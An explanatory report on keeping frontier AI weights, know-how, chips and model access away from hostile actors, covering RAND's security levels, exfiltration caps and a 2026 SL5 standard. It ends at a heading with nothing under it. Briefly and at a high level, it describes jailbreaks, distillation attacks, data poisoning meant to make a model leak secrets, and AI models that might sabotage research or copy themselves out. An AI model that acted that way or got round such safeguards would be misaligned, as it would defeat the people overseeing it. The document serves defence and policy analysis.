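# Advancing AI while keeping sensitive AI technology out of the wrong hands

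## What counts as sensitive AI technology, and why is guarding it costly?

Sensitive AI technology means the models, know-how, data and equipment that could help a hostile state, criminal group, terrorist group or individual do serious harm. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, define frontier AI by what it can do and set no threshold for size or computing power, so the models that count as frontier change as the technology improves.

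These models are sensitive because many of their abilities are dual-use. Export law has long used that term for goods with both civilian and military uses. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from a European think tank, takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export agreement that 42 countries recognise. A broader definition fits AI better, in which a dual-use capability serves both harmful work and protective or scientific work. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who exploits them. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has a narrow range of uses and visible infrastructure. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspecting a model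 therefore reveals little about whether it would be dangerous in a particular user's hands, so most protective measures focus on who gets the technology and under what conditions.

### How developers make a model and sell its use

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During pre-training, developers run huge quantities of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and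 rewards for good answers, and can also train it to refuse dangerous requests.

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model and alter it.

Most customers never receive the file. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), a channel between programs. The company's servers run the model and return only the answer. Because every request passes through those servers, the company can add safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. It can also keep records and close accounts. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them privately, without going through a company's servers.

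### What can reach the wrong hands

Model weights are only one of the things worth guarding. The table lists six, along with how each is usually lost, the main control against that loss, and the drawbacks of that control.

| Asset | How hostile actors obtain it | Main control | Main cost of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | They break into the developer's network, or an insider copies the file | Few copies, and interfaces that let staff use the weights without copying them | Slower research and engineering |
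| Algorithmic insights | They steal code or documents, recruit staff, or overhear a conversation | Compartments, so that each employee sees only what the job requires | Less collaboration, and at the strictest levels less travel and remote work |
| Outputs used for copying | They question the model in bulk through false accounts | Traffic monitoring and identity checks | Extra checks for genuine customers |
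| Dangerous training data | They find it in public sources, or draw on a model that learned from it | Leaving the data out of training, or limiting access to it | Weaker tools for legitimate scientists |
| Advanced chips | They buy through third countries or rent computing remotely | Export controls | Lost sales, retaliation and licensing work for harmless buyers |
| Use of the model | They pose as ordinary users or trick the model | Safeguard classifiers and vetting of users | Refusals and delays for defenders and researchers |

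Most discussions start with a model's weights because they concentrate the value of everything that went into them. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company, but judged them easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data. The weights file is large, at terabytes for the leading models of that time, and few tasks require anyone to read all of it. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise. But a commercial model has to stay online for its customers, which limits how far a developer can isolate the weights.

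Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that some could be explained in a short conversation at a party. Protecting them therefore relies on compartments that limit what each person can know, which makes everyday work harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a company could need isolated facilities and limits on how its researchers travel and communicate to defend against the most capable states.

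A competitor can also learn from a model without obtaining its weights. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and developers routinely do it to their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic responded in part with stricter checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups. The fraudulent accounts had exploited these routes most, but honest users with little money also depend on them.

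Training data are harder to keep secret. As RAND noted, developers often gather them from public sources or buy them from commercial suppliers, so a developer seldom has sole control of them. A developer can still control what its own model learns. Some developers of biological models leave out data on pathogens, which may make the models less useful to people who study disease.

Chips are the only physical item in the table. CFG's main argument for controlling them is that large collections of chips are easier to trace than data, algorithms and models, which are effortless to share. The tool for this is the export control, a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending goods, software or technology to foreigners. This is imprecise for chips, because a rule aimed at each chip cannot distinguish a university cluster from a weapons programme. Several US universities held between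 100 and 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for academic work when CFG wrote. China also responded to the American controls by restricting its own exports of raw materials.

A hostile actor can also use the model itself for the price of a subscription. If safeguards block a request, the user may try a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past them. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who got through filters on chemical and biological questions by claiming a legitimate purpose or using alternative terms. Developers can respond by tightening the filters for everyone. They can also divide users into access tiers, which determine how much of the model's abilities users get based on who they are and what they need. Trusted access is a tier that gives vetted users fewer restrictions on dual-use work. Known defenders then face fewer refusals, but someone has to do the vetting, and newcomers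 have to wait for it.

### Whose hands, and what they want

Hostile actors differ enormously in resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort attackers into five classes. The weakest is roughly one person with some security skills, a few days and up to $1,000. The strongest is a state operation with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. Hostile actors differ just as much in their goals, which matter more than resources when choosing controls.

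**Rival states** want to match or overtake the leading developers and use the results for military and intelligence purposes. Gabbard, then the US intelligence director, told a Senate committee in 2026 that China was the most capable competitor in AI (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). US intelligence agencies judged the year before that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030. They also judged that the Chinese military probably planned to use language models for fake news, false personas and network attacks, according to BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*. These are one government's judgements about its main rival, and they describe intentions more than deeds. Still, a state with its own engineers and data centres has reason to seek weights, insights, chips and bulk outputs that would help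 it build its own AI.

**Criminals** want money, so they need a tool that works now. Few would gain from stealing a model file that takes a data centre to run when an account with an AI service or a downloaded model will do. Bengio and colleagues found underground markets selling ready-made AI attack tools and AI-generated ransomware to buyers with little skill. Gabbard cited a case from August 2025 in which attackers used an AI tool to extort government bodies, health services and religious institutions. Qiao and colleagues count misuse and crime among the most pressing risks because the harm is already occurring. But states can steal for money too. By the American estimate, North Korea probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 and used it to help fund the regime and its weapons.

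**Terrorists and lone actors** want fear, attention or mass casualties, but mostly lack expertise. Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) counted 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025 and found that most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small groups. Their methods have been simple. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported in June 2025 that arson was the most common, followed by bombings and stabbings, and that extremists were using generative AI to produce propaganda and evade content moderation. The graver worry is that AI might provide the expertise they lack. James Fearon, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that advanced AI will upset nuclear deterrence between great powers. He is more concerned that it could enable individuals and small groups to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The European record does not yet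 show this, so the case for guarding against it rests on what models can do and how bad a single successful attack would be.

A measure that works against one of these groups may do nothing against another. Chip controls can slow a state that wants to train its own models, but they do not affect a lone actor with a chatbot account. A classifier that blocks questions about pathogens hinders the lone actor but not a state running a stolen copy of the model. How well computer security works also depends on the attacker. RAND defines security levels from SL1 to SL5, based on the strongest attackers a developer can keep from stealing its model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, places frontier companies at about SL3, which is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders but not better-resourced attackers.

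### Theft and misuse

Someone who misuses a model through a company's service is still a customer. The model runs on the company's machines, so the company can screen each request with classifiers, study the records afterwards and cut the user off. Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malware that contacts an AI service during an attack to generate fresh code, and that loses this ability once the provider suspends the attacker's account. Misuse can still be serious. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, though the developer could see what had happened and act on it.

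When a thief copies a model's weights, the classifiers, records and account controls stay behind on the company's servers. The copy keeps any refusals that the developer trained into the model, but the thief can train them away, as researchers have done with open-weight models. The thief needs little else to use the model. RAND listed computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might infer from the file. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND's 2024 estimate for running such a model was less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The theft therefore saves the thief nearly the whole expense. It is also permanent, since no one can recall a copied file.

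Two of the other losses fall between these cases. A company that distils a rival's model is subject to that model's safeguards while it collects answers, but those safeguards do not apply to the model it then trains. Anthropic argues that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's protections. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a copier who wants protections has to build them. Stolen insights do not provide a working model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them as the capacity to build frontier AI, which is worth little to a thief without chips, data and engineers, unless the thief sells the insights to someone who has these.

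### Two errors

A developer can share a model too widely or too narrowly. Sharing it too widely can help attackers, and how much it helps them depends on uplift, which is how much a tool adds to what a person could already do by other means. If a search engine would have served an attacker equally well, withholding the model protects nobody. The evidence on uplift is less settled than the public debate suggests. Bengio and colleagues report that early trials on tasks related to biological weapons found little or no uplift over internet access, while a later trial with safeguards removed found a substantial effect. They also caution that the early trials were small and that better models soon made them outdated. A developer that waits for firm evidence may get it only after the weights are public and can't be taken back.

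Restricting AI too tightly weakens cyber defense. Finding and exploiting a flaw takes largely the same skills as finding and fixing it, so a model that refuses every question about cyberattacks also refuses to help the people who protect hospitals and power grids. Defenders are further disadvantaged because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, operators of critical systems need assurance that a tool is reliable before they adopt it, while attackers do not. In biology, too much restriction hinders research into drugs and diagnostics. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody records the vulnerability that a defender would have found with a better model, or the experiment that a scientist gave up after a refusal.

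Some restrictions aim to give defenders a capability before attackers have it. Developers have begun to limit certain cyber and biology products to vetted organisations, which in cybersecurity can give defenders time to find and repair flaws before similar tools spread. This head start helps only if defenders use it, and it ends when another supplier offers the same capability without conditions. Even before then, users who meet too many refusals may switch to a less careful company or download an open-weight model. The original developer then loses the customer and any chance of noticing if they are preparing an attack.

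## How could a model's weights be stolen, and what would stop the thief?

Most of today's vocabulary for weight security comes from a 2024 RAND study. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 specialists, including security staff from frontier AI companies, government security officials and experts on insider threats. They listed the ways an attacker could reach a model's weights and asked the specialists how feasible each one was for attackers of different strength. The answers shaped five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level assumes stronger attackers than the one below it, and generally adds protections against the attacks that become realistic at that strength. RAND offered the levels as a rough guide, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Researchers and journalists have since used them as a yardstick anyway, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have adapted them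 to the theft of know-how.

### Routes to the weights

RAND described 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four of the categories cover ordinary computer break-ins. An attacker can exploit a software flaw to run code on the developer's machines, use an employee's stolen login, or defeat the access controls. An attacker can also bypass those controls by finding a badly configured server or a forgotten copy of the weights.

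Another category is specific to AI and includes flaws in machine-learning software and attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers, as in distillation. In the other four, attackers can pick up signals that leak from equipment or get data off a computer that has no network connection; break into a building; tamper with a product before the developer buys it; or bribe, blackmail or plant an employee.

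Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against other targets. RAND also pointed to earlier leaks of model weights from Meta and Mistral, and at least one of the leaked models had ranked among the leading models of its day.

A theft usually takes several steps. For example, an intruder might use a stolen login to enter the network, then exploit a software flaw to get into the server that holds the weights. Attackers can also choose among the categories of attack, so a strong defense against one does not make up for a weak defense against another. A developer with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

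The specialists largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed much more about spying, physical entry and suppliers, where states have the greatest advantage. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably feasible only for state-level attackers. RAND warned that public records understate what states can do, because most of their operations never come to light.

### Five attackers and five security levels

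RAND sorted attackers into five classes and matched each to a security level, SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Two-step login, basic encryption, access records, software updates within two weeks |
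| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, outside security tests, a response team on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central copies, interfaces that resist copying, approval by two people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs, a security team of about 100 |
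| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

SL1 and SL2 are mostly good practice that any careful company might follow. From SL3 upwards, the developer has to assume that an attacker already has some unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company or a zero-day (a flaw that the software's maker has not yet found or fixed). RAND therefore recommends independent layers of security, each designed to hold even if all the others fail, with two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL4 the developer also builds protection into hardware at the most critical points instead of relying on software.

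The specialists broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. Consensus on the two highest levels was much weaker, despite the neat scale. Some specialists thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. RAND judged that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024.

### How the main defences work

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies, because a thief needs only the worst-guarded one. At SL3, a developer stores the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make their own copies. Anyone who needs a new full copy, for example to open another data centre, must get approval from several people, including a senior executive.

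Another defence is to reduce the number of people who can access the file. Most staff can work with a model without reading its weights. An interface can accept text and return only the model's answer, and a more flexible one can let researchers adjust the model without seeing the weights. For SL3, RAND suggested letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 access the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some specialists insisted that the total had to fall to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

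Limits on what each employee can do also help against outsiders, since an intruder who takes over an employee's account gets only that employee's permissions. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. At SL4, such changes must also wait at least 24 hours, so an intruder with several stolen accounts can't propose and approve one overnight.

Developers can easily encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but protecting them during use is harder because a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. An attacker who controls the machine could read them at that point. Confidential computing addresses this with a sealed area inside the processor. The key that decrypts the weights stays in this area, where only code that the developer has checked and signed can run. That code sends out only the model's answer.

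The specialists agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step, but the technology was immature in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) found that gaps remained two years later. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection still depended on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs did not cover physical attacks. Current chips also cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data. RAND recommended developing devices that would hold the weights and offer only a narrow interface for AI work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also argues for protecting weights in hardware, including in national security settings where today's sealed processors are not secure enough.

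Suppliers can undermine all of these measures. At SL3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must match the developer's own security. At SL4, the developer also audits the code inside its hardware, and at SL5 it buys only from extremely reliable sources or builds its own. Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers test samples of AI chips before accepting them and inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays.

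A case from April 2026 shows how suppliers can weaken a developer's control. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, which gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned about the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

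Isolated facilities are the most drastic defence. At SL5, the developer keeps all weights on a network with no outside connection, except those being used to serve customers. Guards control the rooms, and staff leave their phones outside. Shielding blocks the equipment's faint electromagnetic signals, which could reveal to a spy what it is processing. Attackers have still got into isolated networks, often through a storage device that someone carried in, so RAND combines isolation with searches, supervision and strict limits on what staff may take out.

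### Limiting how fast data can leave

Because the weights file is so large, a developer can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data can leave its network. The transfer time is the file's size in bits divided by the connection speed. A 1-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits, so copying it out at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office network, takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Under a cap of 1 megabit per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

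However, the thief may not need the whole file. RAND pointed out that models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in 4 bits, so the thief can shrink a file of 16-bit weights to a quarter of its size. Many models also consist of separate specialised parts, and RAND warned that even 25% of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | Under a 1-megabit cap |
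|---|---|---|---|
| The full file | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| A 4-bit version | 250 GB | 33 minutes | 23 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 62.5 GB | 8 minutes | 6 days |

A thief could therefore get a useful model past a 1-megabit cap in much less than 93 days. RAND advised developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. At SL4, it suggested limiting total outflow to about 5% of the size of the weights per year, though it said the exact figure needed more research. For a 1-terabyte model, that is an average of about 13 kilobits per second, some 80 times slower than the 1-megabit cap. At that rate, copying out the full file would take 20 years, and the smallest version in the table about 15 months.

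A cap on outgoing data is most useful when hardware enforces it, for example through a cable that cannot carry more, because an intruder who has taken over every computer inside still can't raise the limit. Unlike most monitoring, the cap works even when nobody has noticed the intruder. But it doesn't stop someone from walking out with a hard drive. It also depends on the model being much larger than the output its users need, so it will stop working if developers learn to build small models that are dangerous.

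RAND's specialists argued heatedly over these caps. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to reconcile with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. The kind of work the model does helps explain the disagreement. A researcher who needs a few pages of results will hardly notice a cap, but a service that answers millions of customers could not operate under a tight one.

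### The 2026 standard for SL5

RAND left SL5 as a rough list of measures, several of which nobody had yet developed. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has begun turning that list into a specification. Its technical track has about 100 members, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Version 0.1 of the standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is dated March 2026. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, which does not imply that they or their companies endorse it.

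The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting systems. It is mainly meant for a company whose models are close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and expect states to try very hard to steal the model.

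The design has two zones. The outer zone is a network with no connection to the outside world, where researchers work and AI models run experiments. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models and only the software needed to train, run and study them. Each enclave sits in a single facility, and its hardware limits how much data can leave it. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively.

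The building requirements come largely from the American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The rooms generally have no windows. Staff enter through double doors that let in one person at a time, and they may not bring in wireless devices or hold video calls inside. The machines that run the protected models sit in racks that block their electromagnetic signals. Data sent between sites pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the data.

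Employees fall into five sensitivity levels based on what they can access. Those at the highest level go through detailed interviews and a new screening every 13 months, and they accept restrictions on their work after they leave. Only they may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and even they may not enter alone.

The standard also covers training data and prompts from outside, which can contain hidden instructions or patterns meant to corrupt a model. Developers would hold all such material in a separate area until automated checks cleared it, and people would review whatever the checks flagged. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

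They also worry about researchers' productivity, which is partly why there are two zones. In the outer zone, AI models can write and run experimental code that no human has fully reviewed, as long as it stays in a confined environment. The slowest procedures apply only to work that touches the weights directly. This is a sensible compromise, but nobody has yet shown that a frontier company could work this way at full speed.

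Much of the standard is unfinished. It sets no figure for the cap on outgoing data, which would have to depend on the model's size and the expected attacker. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable state attackers. If nobody can, training one model across several data centres may become impractical, since large amounts of data could move between sites only on physical media. The researchers mention delivering training updates this way each day as a speculative workaround.

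Staff vetting is another open problem. A private company cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it monitors them. The task force has not decided how to screen foreign nationals to an equivalent standard. For now, a company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance that would give. They do not know whether suitable chips will be available in time. They have also postponed to later versions any measures aimed specifically at AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems, although many of the defences against spies would also help against such models.

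### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by China and other states (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) added that the reviews put both companies at or just below level three, slightly worse than the rating of about SL3 that the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* gave frontier companies earlier in the year.

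The evidence for the exact rating is thin. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes it to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently confirm the report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to its request for comment. Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is fair because many SL3 measures, such as staff permissions and internal interfaces, are hard to judge from outside. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

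Anthropic's own statements support the broader conclusion. According to Faisal, Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It treated sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its existing protections. It also said that no other leading developer was secure enough. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness, so the gap in its defenses against top states is well established. It is less certain whether Anthropic fully meets SL3, but the admission about insiders is evidence that it doesn't, since SL3 is supposed to stop them.

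Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which both date from 2023, tie stronger safeguards to more capable models. RAND reviewed policies of this kind in 2024 and found that they had not yet set out concrete plans for security. The scope of such a policy matters as much as whether the company follows it, because a developer whose policy leaves out state attackers can comply fully and still lose its weights to a state.

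The companies are trying to improve their security. Anthropic says it is investing heavily in it. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that AI companies were recruiting from American intelligence services, and that OpenAI had reportedly hired from the CIA. This fits RAND's advice that an SL4 security team include at least ten people with direct experience of state-level hacking groups. But new staff cannot quickly replace chips and buildings that were designed for a weaker threat.

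### Can any system in daily use keep out a top state?

Some of RAND's specialists thought that no defender could keep out a top state, and past breaches support them. Intruders have broken into American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. A top state can also prepare for years and use any of the 38 attack vectors, while the defender has to cover all of them. RAND agreed in part. It thought that nobody could yet use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

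The SL5 standard largely reflects this point, since it takes the most sensitive models off the internet. The objection is therefore stronger for models that serve the public than for those a company uses only internally.

The usual reply is that security can still make theft from connected systems slower, more expensive and rarer. RAND's estimates give this some support. The top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, by its estimate, but mount only a handful of top-priority ones. A developer that reaches SL4 should stop most of the standard operations, even if a top-priority one would still succeed. To steal the weights, a state would then have to put the company ahead of almost all its other targets.

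Cost is a weaker deterrent than it first appears, because states can reuse their hacking tools, so each additional theft may cost them little. But every use of a secret flaw risks exposing it, which would let defenders everywhere repair it. A well-defended target may force a state to risk several of its best tools at once, which is a real deterrent even for a government with unlimited money.

The value of delaying a thief depends on what the defender wants to protect. A commercial or military lead fades as newer models appear, so a thief who needs a year may end up with something outdated. Dangerous capabilities last longer, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon can still do so a year later. In that case, delay helps only if defenders use the time or detect the theft before it is complete.

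In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make hackers with few resources increasingly powerful. RAND defined its security levels by the attackers they stop, so a developer could keep every safeguard in place and still drop to a lower level as criminals gain skills that only states once had.

The case for stronger security does not depend on security being perfect, because a developer at SL3 is exposed to many state operations every year and one at SL4 to far fewer. This argument assumes that the thief is foreign and works in secret. RAND cautioned that companies would find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose own intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

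### What strict security does to research and customers

Security restrictions start to interfere with daily work at SL3. RAND noted that many popular tools for finding errors in models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, which SL3 forbids. Developers would have to rebuild these tools or confine them to isolated rooms. This slows safety research as well as product development, because safety researchers often need to look inside a model to understand why it misbehaves.

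SL4 goes further, requiring a security review that RAND doubted the most popular machine-learning platforms would pass, because they depend on so much outside code. A company would have to secure them at great effort or write its own. The security team could also veto changes to products, networks and working conditions. At SL5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding around the weights, so researchers would have to get new code tested and signed before trying it on the model.

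Nobody has good figures for how much security measures would slow AI development overall. RAND's specialists disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity, and their estimates of both the benefits and the costs varied widely. Rosen also expects a slowdown. She wants companies to isolate their systems, tighten control over suppliers and restrict employees' access, all of which could delay new models (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

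Customers would notice limits on outgoing data, and a company with millions of users could not serve them under such limits. A cap of 1 megabit per second lets through about 125,000 characters of plain text each second. If each answer appears at 250 characters per second, that is enough for about 500 conversations at once. RAND's suggested limit for SL4 would allow about six conversations at once for a 1-terabyte model in a single installation. Compression, larger models and more installations would raise these numbers, but each new installation would need its own protection.

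The SL5 standard avoids the problem by having no public service. A company that followed it would probably keep its strongest model for internal use and sell weaker ones under lighter protection. Only the weaker models would then be relatively easy to steal, but customers, including hospitals and cyber defenders, would have to wait for the best capabilities. The company would also give up income that could have paid for security.

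Competition makes this harder to accept. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals, while the public bears much of the harm if a dangerous model gets out. This is the main argument for making such measures compulsory. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". Rosen also wants the American government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with companies, which would help with problems they cannot solve alone, such as vetting.

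The SL5 Task Force wants companies to start preparing secure buildings and chips early, because these take years to arrange but do little harm to research before the strict rules come into force. Companies would switch to full protection only when a model warrants it. The risk is that a company waits too long to switch, since the models that most need protection are also the ones it will be most eager to use and sell.

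## Can the know-how behind AI be kept secret without slowing research?

Algorithmic insights are harder to protect than model weights, because a developer can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but the insights are wherever its staff work and talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published security levels for protecting these insights in July 2026.

Insights in AI can be grouped by the stage of development they improve. Some, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), improve training itself. Others refine a model after its main training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, uses people's judgements of a model's answers to guide further training. A third group makes a finished model cheaper to run or more capable, for example by surrounding it with software that lets it use tools.

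About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs about 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) as much computing power to match one whose methods are current. An insight also stays useful from one model to the next. For example, a thief who had learned RLHF before its inventors published it could have used it to improve every later model.

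### Why know-how leaks so easily

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that determine how hard an insight is to guard. The first is its size. A full training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while a new way of phrasing prompts fits into a few sentences. The second is how many people need the insight for their work, since a technique is useless until engineers apply it. The third is where the insight is recorded. A training recipe may exist as code, as a document and in its inventors' memories, and a thief needs only one of these. The fourth is whether outsiders can work it out from a product's behaviour. Once competitors had seen a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, they could copy the idea.

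A valuable insight is hardly easier to protect than any other. The central idea of the transformer is short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Limits on outgoing data can delay the theft of model weights for years, but they don't protect ideas this short. A page of notes has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, so it could be sent out in two seconds even under the SL4 limit RAND suggests for a 1-terabyte model, about 13 kilobits per second.

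Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 44 attack vectors in nine categories. They took 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six that matter mainly for insights:

- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- approaching former employees
- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- poisoning training data so that a model helps to smuggle insights out

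The experts consulted were most worried about secrets leaking through human contact, including careless talk at conferences and social events. They thought that even an amateur could exploit stray passwords, badly configured systems or former employees. A company's own AI tools can also leak secrets. For example, a coding assistant with access to all the company's code may reveal one team's secret to a member of another.

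These ratings come from 20 specialists, most of them in security. Only one was listed as an expert in AI research, and only one in AI safety, so the panel was better qualified to judge how an attack might work than how much a defence would slow researchers down.

### What the five levels ask of a company

The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, assume the same attackers as SL1 to SL5 and add measures to those that protect the weights. A company that thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights may choose, for example, level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

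| Level | Typical measures it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection on important devices, private copies of AI models for internal tests | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it, encrypted devices and messages, exit procedures for leavers, protection for whistleblowers | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, software that watches for unusual staff behaviour, no personal devices or removable storage for AI research | Noticeable |
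| ISL4 | Isolated networks, review of publications and social media, strict rules on foreign travel, remote work only from approved places, a duty to report relationships | Changes how the company operates |
| ISL5 | Work only in shielded and isolated facilities, government-style vetting, separate staff for each top compartment, possibly housing on site | Security comes first even when systems are down |

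Compartments become stricter at each level. At ISL2, a team avoids telling others what they don't need to know. At ISL3, the company lists the people allowed in each compartment, and its login system enforces the list. ISL4 adds encryption and controls inside the operating system, so even an administrator in one compartment can't read files in another. A spy who gets a job at the company can then reach only one area of research. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments, and each compartment may even have its own suppliers.

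A company can therefore reach ISL2 with little harm to research, and defence contractors already work under rules like those of ISL3. Beyond that, secrecy slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting insights to hurt productivity more than protecting weights, because the company has to restrict conversations and travel as well as access to a file. ISL4 also rules out AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. A frontier developer can use its own model instead, but a smaller company might lose one of its most useful tools.

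The specialists agreed that defending against top states requires strong, expensive measures, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost for a particular company. Nobody has measured that cost, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which insights to protect. Like the SL5 Task Force, they advise companies to start early on the measures that take longest to put in place, and they add that some may require government help.

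### Three known leaks

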